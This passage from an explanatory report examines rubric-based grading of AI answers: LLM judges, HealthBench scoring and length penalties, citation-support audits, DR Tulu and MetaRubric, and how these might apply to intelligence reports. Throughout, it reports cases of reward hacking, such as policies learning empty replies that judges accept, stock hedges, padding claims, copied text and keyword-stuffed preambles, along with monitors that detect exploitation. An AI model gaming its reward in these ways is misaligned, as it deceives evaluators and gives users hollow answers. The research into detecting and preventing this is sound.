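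Stock hedges should therefore be found early and spread quickly, because "This assessment is subject to uncertainty" is as easy to write as a blessing. Both points are inferences, since Wang and colleagues did not plant a bias towards hedges. The closest thing they tested was the set of words in the medical run, which came from friendly closings such as "feel free". The odds ratios also never rose much above 1, so they show that a policy is late to find features that conflict with good answers, but not how much sooner it finds features strongly associated with good answers.

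### Frequency and acceptance

The odds ratio leaves out how often the policy produces a feature in the first place. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined that with how often the judge wrongly accepts the feature. They call the product exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the share of answers that consist of the pattern, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it as correct. In their runs *N* was 256, so if the pattern makes up 4 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it half the time, there are about five undeserved rewards per step.

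Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging each answer against a reference. Such judges sometimes accept empty replies, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the model wrote such replies only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first taught it to produce them at controlled rates.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. Above that level, the time a pattern took to take off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

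This strengthens the case that models find stock hedges early, since they don't have to be taught to write them. But the threshold of 1.92 doesn't apply here, because an empty reply earned the full reward in Lyu and colleagues' runs, while a caveat earns only part of a rubric score and the rest depends on the content.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The reason lies in how the algorithm compares answers within a group. If *q* is the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

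$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

With one accepted answer in eight, this is about 2.5, and with six in eight it is about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when the other answers fail than when many of them succeed. For intelligence questions, this suggests that stock caveats would be reinforced most where the policy's knowledge of the country is weakest, because its answers there can earn few points for evidence and reasoning.

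In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first, and the judge accepted the second more reliably. Caveats could change in a similar way. A policy might start with a specific remark about a source, which a judge accepts on some questions, and end with a general remark that the judge accepts on all of them.

### Boilerplate without training

A judge's preferences can shape text even when nobody trains a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrites a model's instructions and uses a judge to score the results. One judge gave heavy credit for certain keywords. The optimiser changed the instructions so that the model added a rigid, meaningless preamble full of those keywords to every explanation, and the scores went up.

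This case is a single incident, but it complements CHERRL usefully because nobody had planted the bias. It is also closer to what an intelligence agency might do. An office that adjusts a drafting tool's instructions until its reports pass an automated check of the tradecraft standards is running the same kind of search by hand.

Reading the reports one at a time may not reveal the problem, because a stock caveat looks reasonable in any single report. Wang and colleagues tested several ways to detect exploitation from prompts, answers and total scores alone. A monitor that examined fixed points in training separately gave no alert in three of the six runs, even when given the scores. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones and counted suspicious phrases detected exploitation in all six, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average.

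## HealthBench: rewarding a hedge only where there is doubt

A rubric that requires a caveat in every report will lead to stock caveats. The alternative, which the medical benchmark HealthBench uses, is to decide for each question whether anything is uncertain and what a good answer would say about it.

### How the score works

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health worker, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to attach criteria to each conversation. There are 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

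Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge model checks them one at a time. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{met}} p_j}{\sum_{p_j > 0} p_j}$$

In HealthBench, an answer loses points for a fault but earns none for avoiding one. The formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, credits an answer for each listed fault it avoids.

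*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a project that trains models with rubrics of this kind, includes a case in which a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The table shows how answers score on three of the case's 15 criteria. The stock reply in the last column is invented: "Evidence in this area is limited, so please consult a doctor."

| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Baseline model | Trained model | Stock reply |
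|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tea works as well as antidepressants | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that the tea may help mood but is not enough as the only treatment | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Discusses trial evidence and keeps its uncertainty | +7 | 0 | +7 | 0 |
| **Score** | **out of 15** | **−0.67** | **1.00** | **0.00** |

Adding the stock reply to the baseline answer would leave its score at −0.67, because the reply would not remove the false claim or supply any of the missing content.

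The final step affects comparisons between published scores. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, allows negative scores for single answers and limits only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. The baseline and trained answers above would then average 0.17, compared with 0.50 if each answer's score cannot go below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's test of its own medical assistant, uses the second method in its pseudocode, which inflates the score of any model that makes serious mistakes.

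### Three kinds of doubt

HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes. One of the largest, "responding under uncertainty", has 1,071 conversations, or 21.4 per cent of the total. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 711 conversations that physicians had sorted into three groups. The labels in the table come from the released data, and the examples are invented.

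| Label | Meaning | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reducible uncertainty | Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | "How much paracetamol can I give my child?" | Ask for the child's weight, or give the dose for each weight range |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | The medical question itself has no clear answer | "Does this supplement prevent migraines?" | Explain what the trials found and what they leave open |
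| No uncertainty | Neither applies | "Will antibiotics cure my cold?" | Say no |

"Please consult a doctor" does none of these things, but whether it loses points depends on the exact wording of the criteria. In a related theme on emergencies, some cases are urgent only if certain risk factors are present. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the criterion in the released data requires the model to ask about those factors before deciding, while the version in the appendix to OpenAI's paper also accepts advice for each possible situation. A model that writes "if you have chest pain, call an ambulance; if not, see your doctor this week" could fail the first version and pass the second.

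An example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows that a fairly general hedge can still earn full credit. A user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. One 5-point criterion is "Use appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas", and another, also worth 5, rewards answering and recommending professional advice. The assistant earned all 10 points after replying that it could not diagnose the headache from so little information, listing possible causes from dehydration to infection, and advising the user to see a health professional.

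The user had ruled out follow-up questions, so a general answer may have been nearly the best the assistant could give. But the opening that earned the points would suit almost any headache, and an answer could meet the criterion without anything more specific, such as the warning signs that would make this headache an emergency.

HealthBench combines criteria specific to one conversation, like those about saffron tea, with 34 "consensus" criteria for general behaviours that physicians agreed were important. The consensus criteria are used across 3,671 conversations, but physicians decide which ones apply to each conversation, so a stock hedge can't earn these points everywhere. Where a general hedging criterion does apply, it has the same weakness as "expresses uncertainty" in the ten-point rubric for intelligence reports.

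Two other medical rubrics address this weakness directly. One of the general criteria in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, is whether a system avoids "substituting substantive content with generic disclaimers". *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a generic hedge gets a 2. To get a 5, an answer must explain the main sources of doubt and, where relevant, a next step that would reduce it. This is close to the distinction between formulaic and substantive hedges, but it makes the judge's task harder because the judge has to know the main sources of doubt.

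### How models score on uncertain cases

OpenAI's recent reports give overall scores without a breakdown by theme, while *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives one for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The 821 overviews on the uncertainty theme earned 47.1 per cent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, the second-best result of the seven themes. But of the 625 whose rubrics penalised inaccurate or harmful content, 27.5 per cent incurred at least one penalty, the second-worst result. Readers of these overviews would often have got relevant information together with a serious mistake.

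These percentages cover only some of the criteria. HealthBench counts asking for missing details separately, under context awareness, so the result is weak evidence of how well the overviews handled doubt that a question could have reduced.

On the subset of conversations graded only on consensus criteria, every OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra scores between 94 and 97 per cent. The subset covers all seven themes, not only hedging, and scores this high make it hard to tell good hedging from adequate hedging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench as a whole. The card recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of requests from clinicians, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 after adjustment for length.

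### Agreement between doctors and the judge

OpenAI compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had decided whether answers met the consensus criteria. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Physicians agreed with one another between 55 and 75 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with them about as often. That is a reasonable result for the judge, but it also means that the physicians' decisions are an inconsistent standard.

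Borgohain and Mariathas looked at where the physicians disagreed. On the uncertainty theme, they split over 19.2 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any theme. (A case here is one answer checked against one criterion.) The rate depended strongly on the kind of doubt:

| Kind of doubt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

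Doctors could apparently agree on how to answer unsettled medical questions. They found it harder to agree when information was missing, perhaps because some would ask for it first and others would give provisional advice. *JADE* (2026) tests a different automated grading method on HealthBench. It also had mixed results on uncertainty and on seeking context, and attributes them to the subjective judgement of when to ask or express doubt.

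The difference is large, but the labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and most cases had just two graders. The figures also measure disagreement about answers, not about which of the three groups a conversation belonged to. The emergency theme gives some idea of how common the second kind was, as physicians reached no majority on the category for 29 of its 482 conversations (6 per cent).

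Changing the judge can change scores far more than this disagreement suggests. Inspect Evals reran part of the test with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge from the Scale AI runs. On 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in OpenAI's paper. Its score on the standard test rose only from 35 to 38.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was probably a more lenient judge, and this seems to have mattered most where good answers were rare.

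### Paying for length

OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use length to raise HealthBench scores without improving the answers. Its recent reports therefore adjust scores to a standard length of 2,000 characters:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - \beta \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

Here *S* is the raw score out of 100, *L* is the average length in characters, and β is the penalty for each 500 characters over 2,000. The penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on the consensus subset. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus at the same rate. The models' instructions don't mention the penalty.

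The HealthBench scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the later card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | +1.4 | 58.3 |

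GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. On raw scores, GPT-6 Astra would look worse than GPT-5.

The same rate can be applied to the Scale AI result. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the trained policy gained 6.5 points on HealthBench questions while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's adjustment for that growth would be 8.2 points, more than the whole gain. The comparison is rough because the two teams calculate scores differently.

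Some developers report raw scores first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, reports a raw score of 41.87 on HealthBench Hard for its medical model, the highest of the models it compares in the same mode. GPT-5.1's raw score on that subset was almost the same, at 41.4, but fell to 25.4 after adjustment.

Developers can also optimise for a scoring formula once they know it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models whose developers looked for the answer length that scored best on HealthBench Professional, then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which is worth 4.7 points at OpenAI's rate. In this case, readers may have benefited too, since the system was told to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs.

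Rubric training does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words), and training on human-written rubrics reduced this to 425. This suggests that the longer answers in the Scale AI runs were not inevitable. However, the paper warns that short answers can also result from shortcuts, such as following a template.

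The length adjustment lowers a HealthBench score by 0.6 points on the 100-point scale for a stock caveat of 100 characters, a small loss if no criterion rewards the caveat. But if a rubric has 50 positive points and gives 5 of them for general hedging, the same caveat earns 10 points on that scale, about 17 times the penalty. Preventing stock hedges therefore depends much more on the criteria than on the length penalty.

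### Sorting intelligence questions

A similar rubric for intelligence would start by sorting the questions. The invented examples below return to the country that may devalue its currency.

| Kind of doubt | Question | Earns points | Loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible | "How large are the central bank's reserves?" | Gives a range, and says which source could narrow it | Gives one figure without a basis |
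| Irreducible for now | "Will the government devalue this year?" (ministers have not decided) | Gives a probability, what it depends on and an early sign | Claims certainty, or says only that the situation is fluid |
| None | "Did the official exchange rate change last month?" (the bank publishes it) | Answers yes or no | Adds a caveat |

Under this rubric, the sentence "this assessment is subject to uncertainty" would earn no points in any row and would lose points in the last one. The doubt caused by Report A's missing source inside the naval command would count as reducible if the agency could recruit another source in time.

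That condition makes the sorting difficult. *ClinAlign* (2026), which uses a similar three-way division in medicine, calls doubt reducible if follow-up questions can resolve it, and irreducible if it takes an examination or a test. So the label depends on what the person answering can do, which in intelligence may be secret. A rater who doesn't know that the agency has an informant in the central bank would put the reserves question in the wrong row, and even a correct label would be out of date if the informant were arrested the next day.

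Physicians sorting a HealthBench conversation see everything the model sees, and they share a body of medical knowledge. But intelligence raters may not have clearance for the sources behind a report, and an adversary may be trying to deceive them, for example by planting a document that makes a doubtful question look settled.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, uses disagreement among physicians to identify ambiguous cases. Agencies could do the same with analysts, but experts who share a mistaken assumption will agree. In October 2002, a panel of US analysts might well have classed the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as free of doubt. An analyst who questioned Curve Ball's credibility would then have lost points, even though that caveat would have been the most useful one in the report.

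Agencies could try the method on old questions whose answers are now known. Raters should see only what analysts knew at the time, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to underestimate how uncertain it was. Grading reports on new questions would still be expensive. OpenAI can reuse its physicians' criteria for every model it tests, but an agency would need new criteria for almost every report, written by people who know the subject about as well as the report's author.

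## Source notes: checking whether a citation supports its claim

A source note helps a reader find the evidence behind a statement and decide how far to trust it. AI systems often cite pages that don't support what they wrote. Even a page that does support the claim may not be trustworthy.

### What the US rules require

The sourcing standard in ICD 203 refers analysts for details to ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which describes three main elements.

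| Element | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the source's originator, identifier, title, date and page | Required when the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects the source's quality, such as access, motive, bias, age or possible deception | Required in the text or the endnote |
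| Source summary statement | Strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which matter most, and which corroborate or conflict | Strongly encouraged |

Report A from the worked example said that a navy had moved half its patrol craft to another coast. An endnote might read "Port authority, harbour notice 114, 3 June, page 2". With that, a reader can find the notice. A descriptor might add that "the port authority logs departures from the naval harbour but not returns, so some of the craft may be back". Only the descriptor tells the reader how the claim could be wrong. (Both notes are invented.)

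Under the directive, analysts should also avoid exhaustive source lists and may not add background references merely to show how much they read. They should cite the most original source available. If a reader who opened that source would not see why it matters, analysts must explain its relevance in the text.

Descriptors can still become formulaic. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document and give a reason for any substantial change. This stops them from quietly improving a source's reputation, but a stock phrase in the original can also pass into every report that cites the document.

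ODNI extended its rules in December 2024 with a standard for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

### How often cited pages back the claims

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences, paired them with their citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. A language-model judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

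| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

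A grader who checked only that citations exist and lead to relevant pages would give GPT-5.4 nearly full marks, although the judge found support for fewer than half of its cited claims. All 14 models show a gap between relevance and support, though they are no longer the latest.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92 per cent. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources. For a grader, a long list of sources is therefore a poor sign of careful research.

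Other audits give quite different figures. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected answers from public products such as Perplexity and Copilot. They compared the sources each statement cited with the sources that supported it, and found a citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent. Some products also listed many links that no statement cited, much like the background references that ODNI forbids.

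*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from a 2025 benchmark, ranging from 78 per cent for OpenAI's agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. PwC took some of its questions from the same benchmark, so the questions alone probably don't explain the difference. The audits tested different systems, and the auditors also had to decide what counts as a citation and as support. For example, the PwC program treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence.

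Partial support matters even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 per cent and was the wrong paper in 15.9 per cent. A yes/no judge has to count each partly supported claim as either supported or unsupported. The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) use a separate verdict for partial support and tell the judge to preserve dates, conditions and denominators. A judge following them would catch a report that cites a figure for one province as if it covered the whole country.

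### Judges that reject good citations

Some of the apparent failures are mistakes by the judge. In a follow-up at PwC, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight judges on a long report after altering about 60 per cent of its claims, for example by changing dates or swapping cause and effect. A person reviewed the correct verdict for each of the 624 pairs of claim and citation.

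The judges rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest alterations and almost all of the plain ones. But they also rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of the citations that did support their claims. If *s* is the true share of supported claims, the share a judge reports is

$$\text{reported} = s\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - s)\,\text{FPR}$$

where FNR is the rate at which it rejects good citations and FPR the rate at which it accepts bad ones. GPT-5.4-mini had an FNR of 18 per cent, and its published scores imply an FPR of about 14. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are 47 and about 2. If 70 per cent of a report's citations were sound, the first judge would report about 61 per cent and the second about 38. These error rates come from a single report full of planted mistakes, so they may not carry over to ordinary reports, but they show how much an audit can depend on its judge.

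A strict judge could also encourage hedging. Suppose an analyst's tool writes that reserves fell to $4.8 billion in May and cites the right table, but the judge overlooks the figure. The vaguer sentence "reserves are under pressure" would be easier for the judge to match to the page. Leung and colleagues warn that training with such a judge might teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little, but they did not train a model to test this.

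### DR Tulu: criteria that change during training

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search and write cited reports. They started from Qwen3-8B and first had it imitate about 16,000 examples, most of them by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning followed, with a rubric for each question that changed as the model did:

1. Before training, a search finds material on the question, and a language model writes initial criteria from it. These stay in place throughout.
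2. At each training step, the policy searches and writes eight answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the algorithm updates the policy.
5. The system deletes any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the widest spread of scores.

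Search made the criteria more specific. A specific criterion names the benchmarks an answer should discuss instead of just requiring it to discuss benchmarks. Of the criteria written without search, 22 per cent were specific, compared with 56 per cent of the initial search-based ones and 52 per cent of those added during training. A stock phrase is much less likely to satisfy a criterion that names a fact.

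Some of the new negative criteria penalise tricks that the policy has learned. One trick was to copy retrieved text word for word. A copied sentence matches its source, so it scores well on citations, but the reader gets excerpts instead of an analysis. In a small demonstration with a single question asking for a survey paper, some answers contained irrelevant Python code. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against the code, which then became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric.

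The same method could in principle penalise stock caveats, but Shao and colleagues report no such case. GPT-4.1 receives only eight answers to one question, too few to show that a caveat is stock. The rule for keeping criteria could even encourage stock caveats for a while. If three of the eight answers mention uncertainty, a criterion that rewards any mention of it produces widely varying scores, so the system keeps it. The system deletes the criterion only once all eight answers mention uncertainty, and nothing then rewards the policy for dropping the caveat.

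### How DR Tulu rewards citations

A separate reward covers citations. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a judge gives each claim *c* two marks. The first, *r*, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The second, *p*, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if not. The two combine into a score for the claim, and the scores into a reward:

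$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r\,p}{r + p}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{f} + 0.4\,v$$

Here $\overline{f}$ is the average over all claims, and *v* is the share of citations that point to a text the model retrieved. The first part gives no credit for a relevant source that doesn't support the claim. The second part checks only that the cited texts were retrieved, so it adds 0.4 when every citation is real, even if none is relevant.

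A claim without a citation gets full marks if the judge decides that it doesn't need one. This is sensible for common knowledge, but it leaves room for padding. Take a report with four claims: one fully supported, one partly supported, one with a relevant source that doesn't back it, and one that lacks a citation it needs. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, and if all the citations are real, the reward is 0.65. Now add four sentences such as "the situation may change". If the model that extracts claims counts them and the judge agrees that they need no source, the reward rises to about 0.83. Nothing about the evidence has improved. (The report is invented, and Shao and colleagues do not describe this trick.)

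They switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and slowed training. In a comparison that ran to step 1,300, leaving it off didn't lower the average score across four benchmarks, which was 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. But citation quality later dropped in the main run, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. Without the reward, citation quality apparently declines eventually, and a short comparison can miss this.

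The finished model cites much better than it did before reinforcement learning. The table shows results on 100 questions about scientific literature. Precision is roughly the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is roughly the share of claims with adequate support.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
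| DR Tulu | 90.5 | 71.6 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 | 65.8 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 | 57.7 |

The comparison with OpenAI is not quite fair, because DR Tulu cites short passages and OpenAI's agent cites whole web pages, which the testers had to download and search for support. The gain over DR Tulu's own starting point is more convincing, but it doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed. In a separate test, changing criteria added at most about 2 points to the benchmark average compared with using only the initial search-based criteria.

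In a further test on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, the judge had to count a source as supporting the claim if only the source's title was available and the title looked relevant. This instruction builds in the "topical alignment" error described earlier, a weakness that matters for source notes.

One of DR Tulu's published answers from this test contains a good caveat. It says the model found no direct electrical measurements for the variant in question and lists experiments that would settle how the variant causes disease. The answer's closing section returns to the same gap but adds little.

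### MetaRubric: no credit without support

DR Tulu's citation reward is separate from the rubric, so an answer can earn rubric points for a claim it never supports. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) build support into every criterion. They start from an error they call "vacuous credit", in which a judge passes a criterion even though the answer leaves out what the criterion requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it.

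To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two copies of each answer, removing the content that the criterion required from one and some generic statements from the other. The judges then scored the copies.

| Judge | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
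| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The required content made a difference of only 11 points for the older judge and 25 for the newer one. Some of the original credits may have been undeserved, leaving little required content to delete. That would still be a problem for a rubric, because the judge would have been giving points for something else.

MetaRubric replaces the single verdict with three scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest one counts:

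$$\rho = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required content, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. Suppose a report gives the central bank's reserves as $9 billion but cites a page with no such figure. Scores of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 would average 0.7, but the criterion earns only 0.2, the lowest of the three, so high scores for satisfaction and coverage can't make up for missing evidence. The method still depends on the judge noticing the gap when asked about it directly.

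For each training question, a model also writes a second version with one important fact changed, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and adjusts the rubric to match. The policy answers both versions, and the algorithm compares all the answers in one group. An answer that doesn't account for the changed fact loses credit wherever the rubric depends on it. A small model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, which it can do only if that answer contains the facts.

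Altered cases would work well for testing source notes. An agency could write two versions of a file on the central bank official, one in which the official's past estimates were accurate and one in which they tended to be too high. A useful note would differ between the two versions. "Sources vary in reliability" should get no credit because it would fit both.

Fan and Yoon report gains on four medical benchmarks. The clearest gain is on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe, so no judge can inflate the score.

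| Model | Untrained | Standard rubric training | Best other training algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beats standard training by 6 to 20 points but the best alternative by less than 2. For Qwen3-8B, the lead is 0.2 points, or one question out of 500, and each result comes from one training run. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks, scores fell by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.6 on a test with dental X-rays. Scores fell more (by 3.2 and 4.4 points) when they froze the wording and weights of the criteria, which MetaRubric otherwise revises during training. The evidence checks seem to help, but they account for only part of a modest gain.

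### What a citation check cannot settle

All these methods compare a claim with a text, but they don't establish whether the text is true. A claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, citing Curve Ball's reporting, would have passed because he said so. A forged document can support a claim better than a genuine one, since the forger can write exactly what the analyst hopes to find. ODNI lists possible deception as something a descriptor may cover, but a judge that reads only the cited text has little basis for assessing it.

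Checking citations one at a time also doesn't show whether two sources are independent, so a judge would give both citations full marks even if one source was only repeating the other. Suppose a policymaker thinks it equally likely that a government has or hasn't decided to devalue its currency, and each of two officials is three times as likely to report a decision if there is one as if there isn't. One report raises the probability of a decision to 75 per cent. Two independent reports multiply the odds by nine and raise it to 90 per cent. If the second official heard the news from the first, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 75 per cent.

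Software can sometimes trace two news articles to the same press release, and ODNI's preference for the most original source reduces the risk of counting them as independent. Recognizing that two informants both get their news from the same colonel requires knowing how each of them learned it. This makes the summary statement, which should identify the sources that meaningfully corroborate each other, both valuable and hard to grade.

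The judge may not be allowed to open classified sources, which makes those citations harder to check. ODNI lets analysts leave details out of an endnote to keep its classification no higher than the text's, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source. Versions for public release contain no sourcing.

An automatic grader needs a rule for citations it can't check. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15 per cent of web pages that they couldn't open. Doing the same with an intelligence report could exclude the sources that matter most. Counting uncheckable citations as failures would penalise analysts for using secret sources, while counting them as passes would teach the model being trained to cite documents that the grader can't read. Running the grader on a classified network would help with some of these citations, but even there, agencies may keep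 an informant's identity and record out of the available documents.

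## Changing how criteria are chosen and combined

MetaRubric gives each criterion the lowest of three scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, applies a similar idea to groups of criteria, so that meeting several easy, optional criteria can't make up for missing an essential one. Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor, two other fixes, still add up separate verdicts. Rubric Dropout hides part of the rubric at each training step, and RubricArmor checks for weak criteria before training begins.

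### Why a sum favours easy criteria

Under a weighted sum, a policy's expected score on a question is

$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that its answer meets criterion *i*. Each criterion adds its share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet and whatever happens to the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care with reminding the patient to stay hydrated. With equal weights, the two pay the same. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but the model can already write the reminder, so training finds reminders a quicker way to raise the score. The paper offers this as an argument about what the reward encourages, not as a proof of what the algorithm will do.

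Criteria with equal weights can still differ in how much they influence the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a judge returns graded scores, the criteria whose scores differ most between good and bad answers affect the total most. Since judges recognise a caveat more easily than sound support for a judgement, this probably makes such a rubric favour caveats even more.

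The September paper trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical questions and scored their answers on HealthBench for "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage measures how well an answer meets the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness measures how well it meets the physicians' consensus criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear. Training the smaller model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a wordy answer.

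The researchers also measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Groups rewritten with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
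| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

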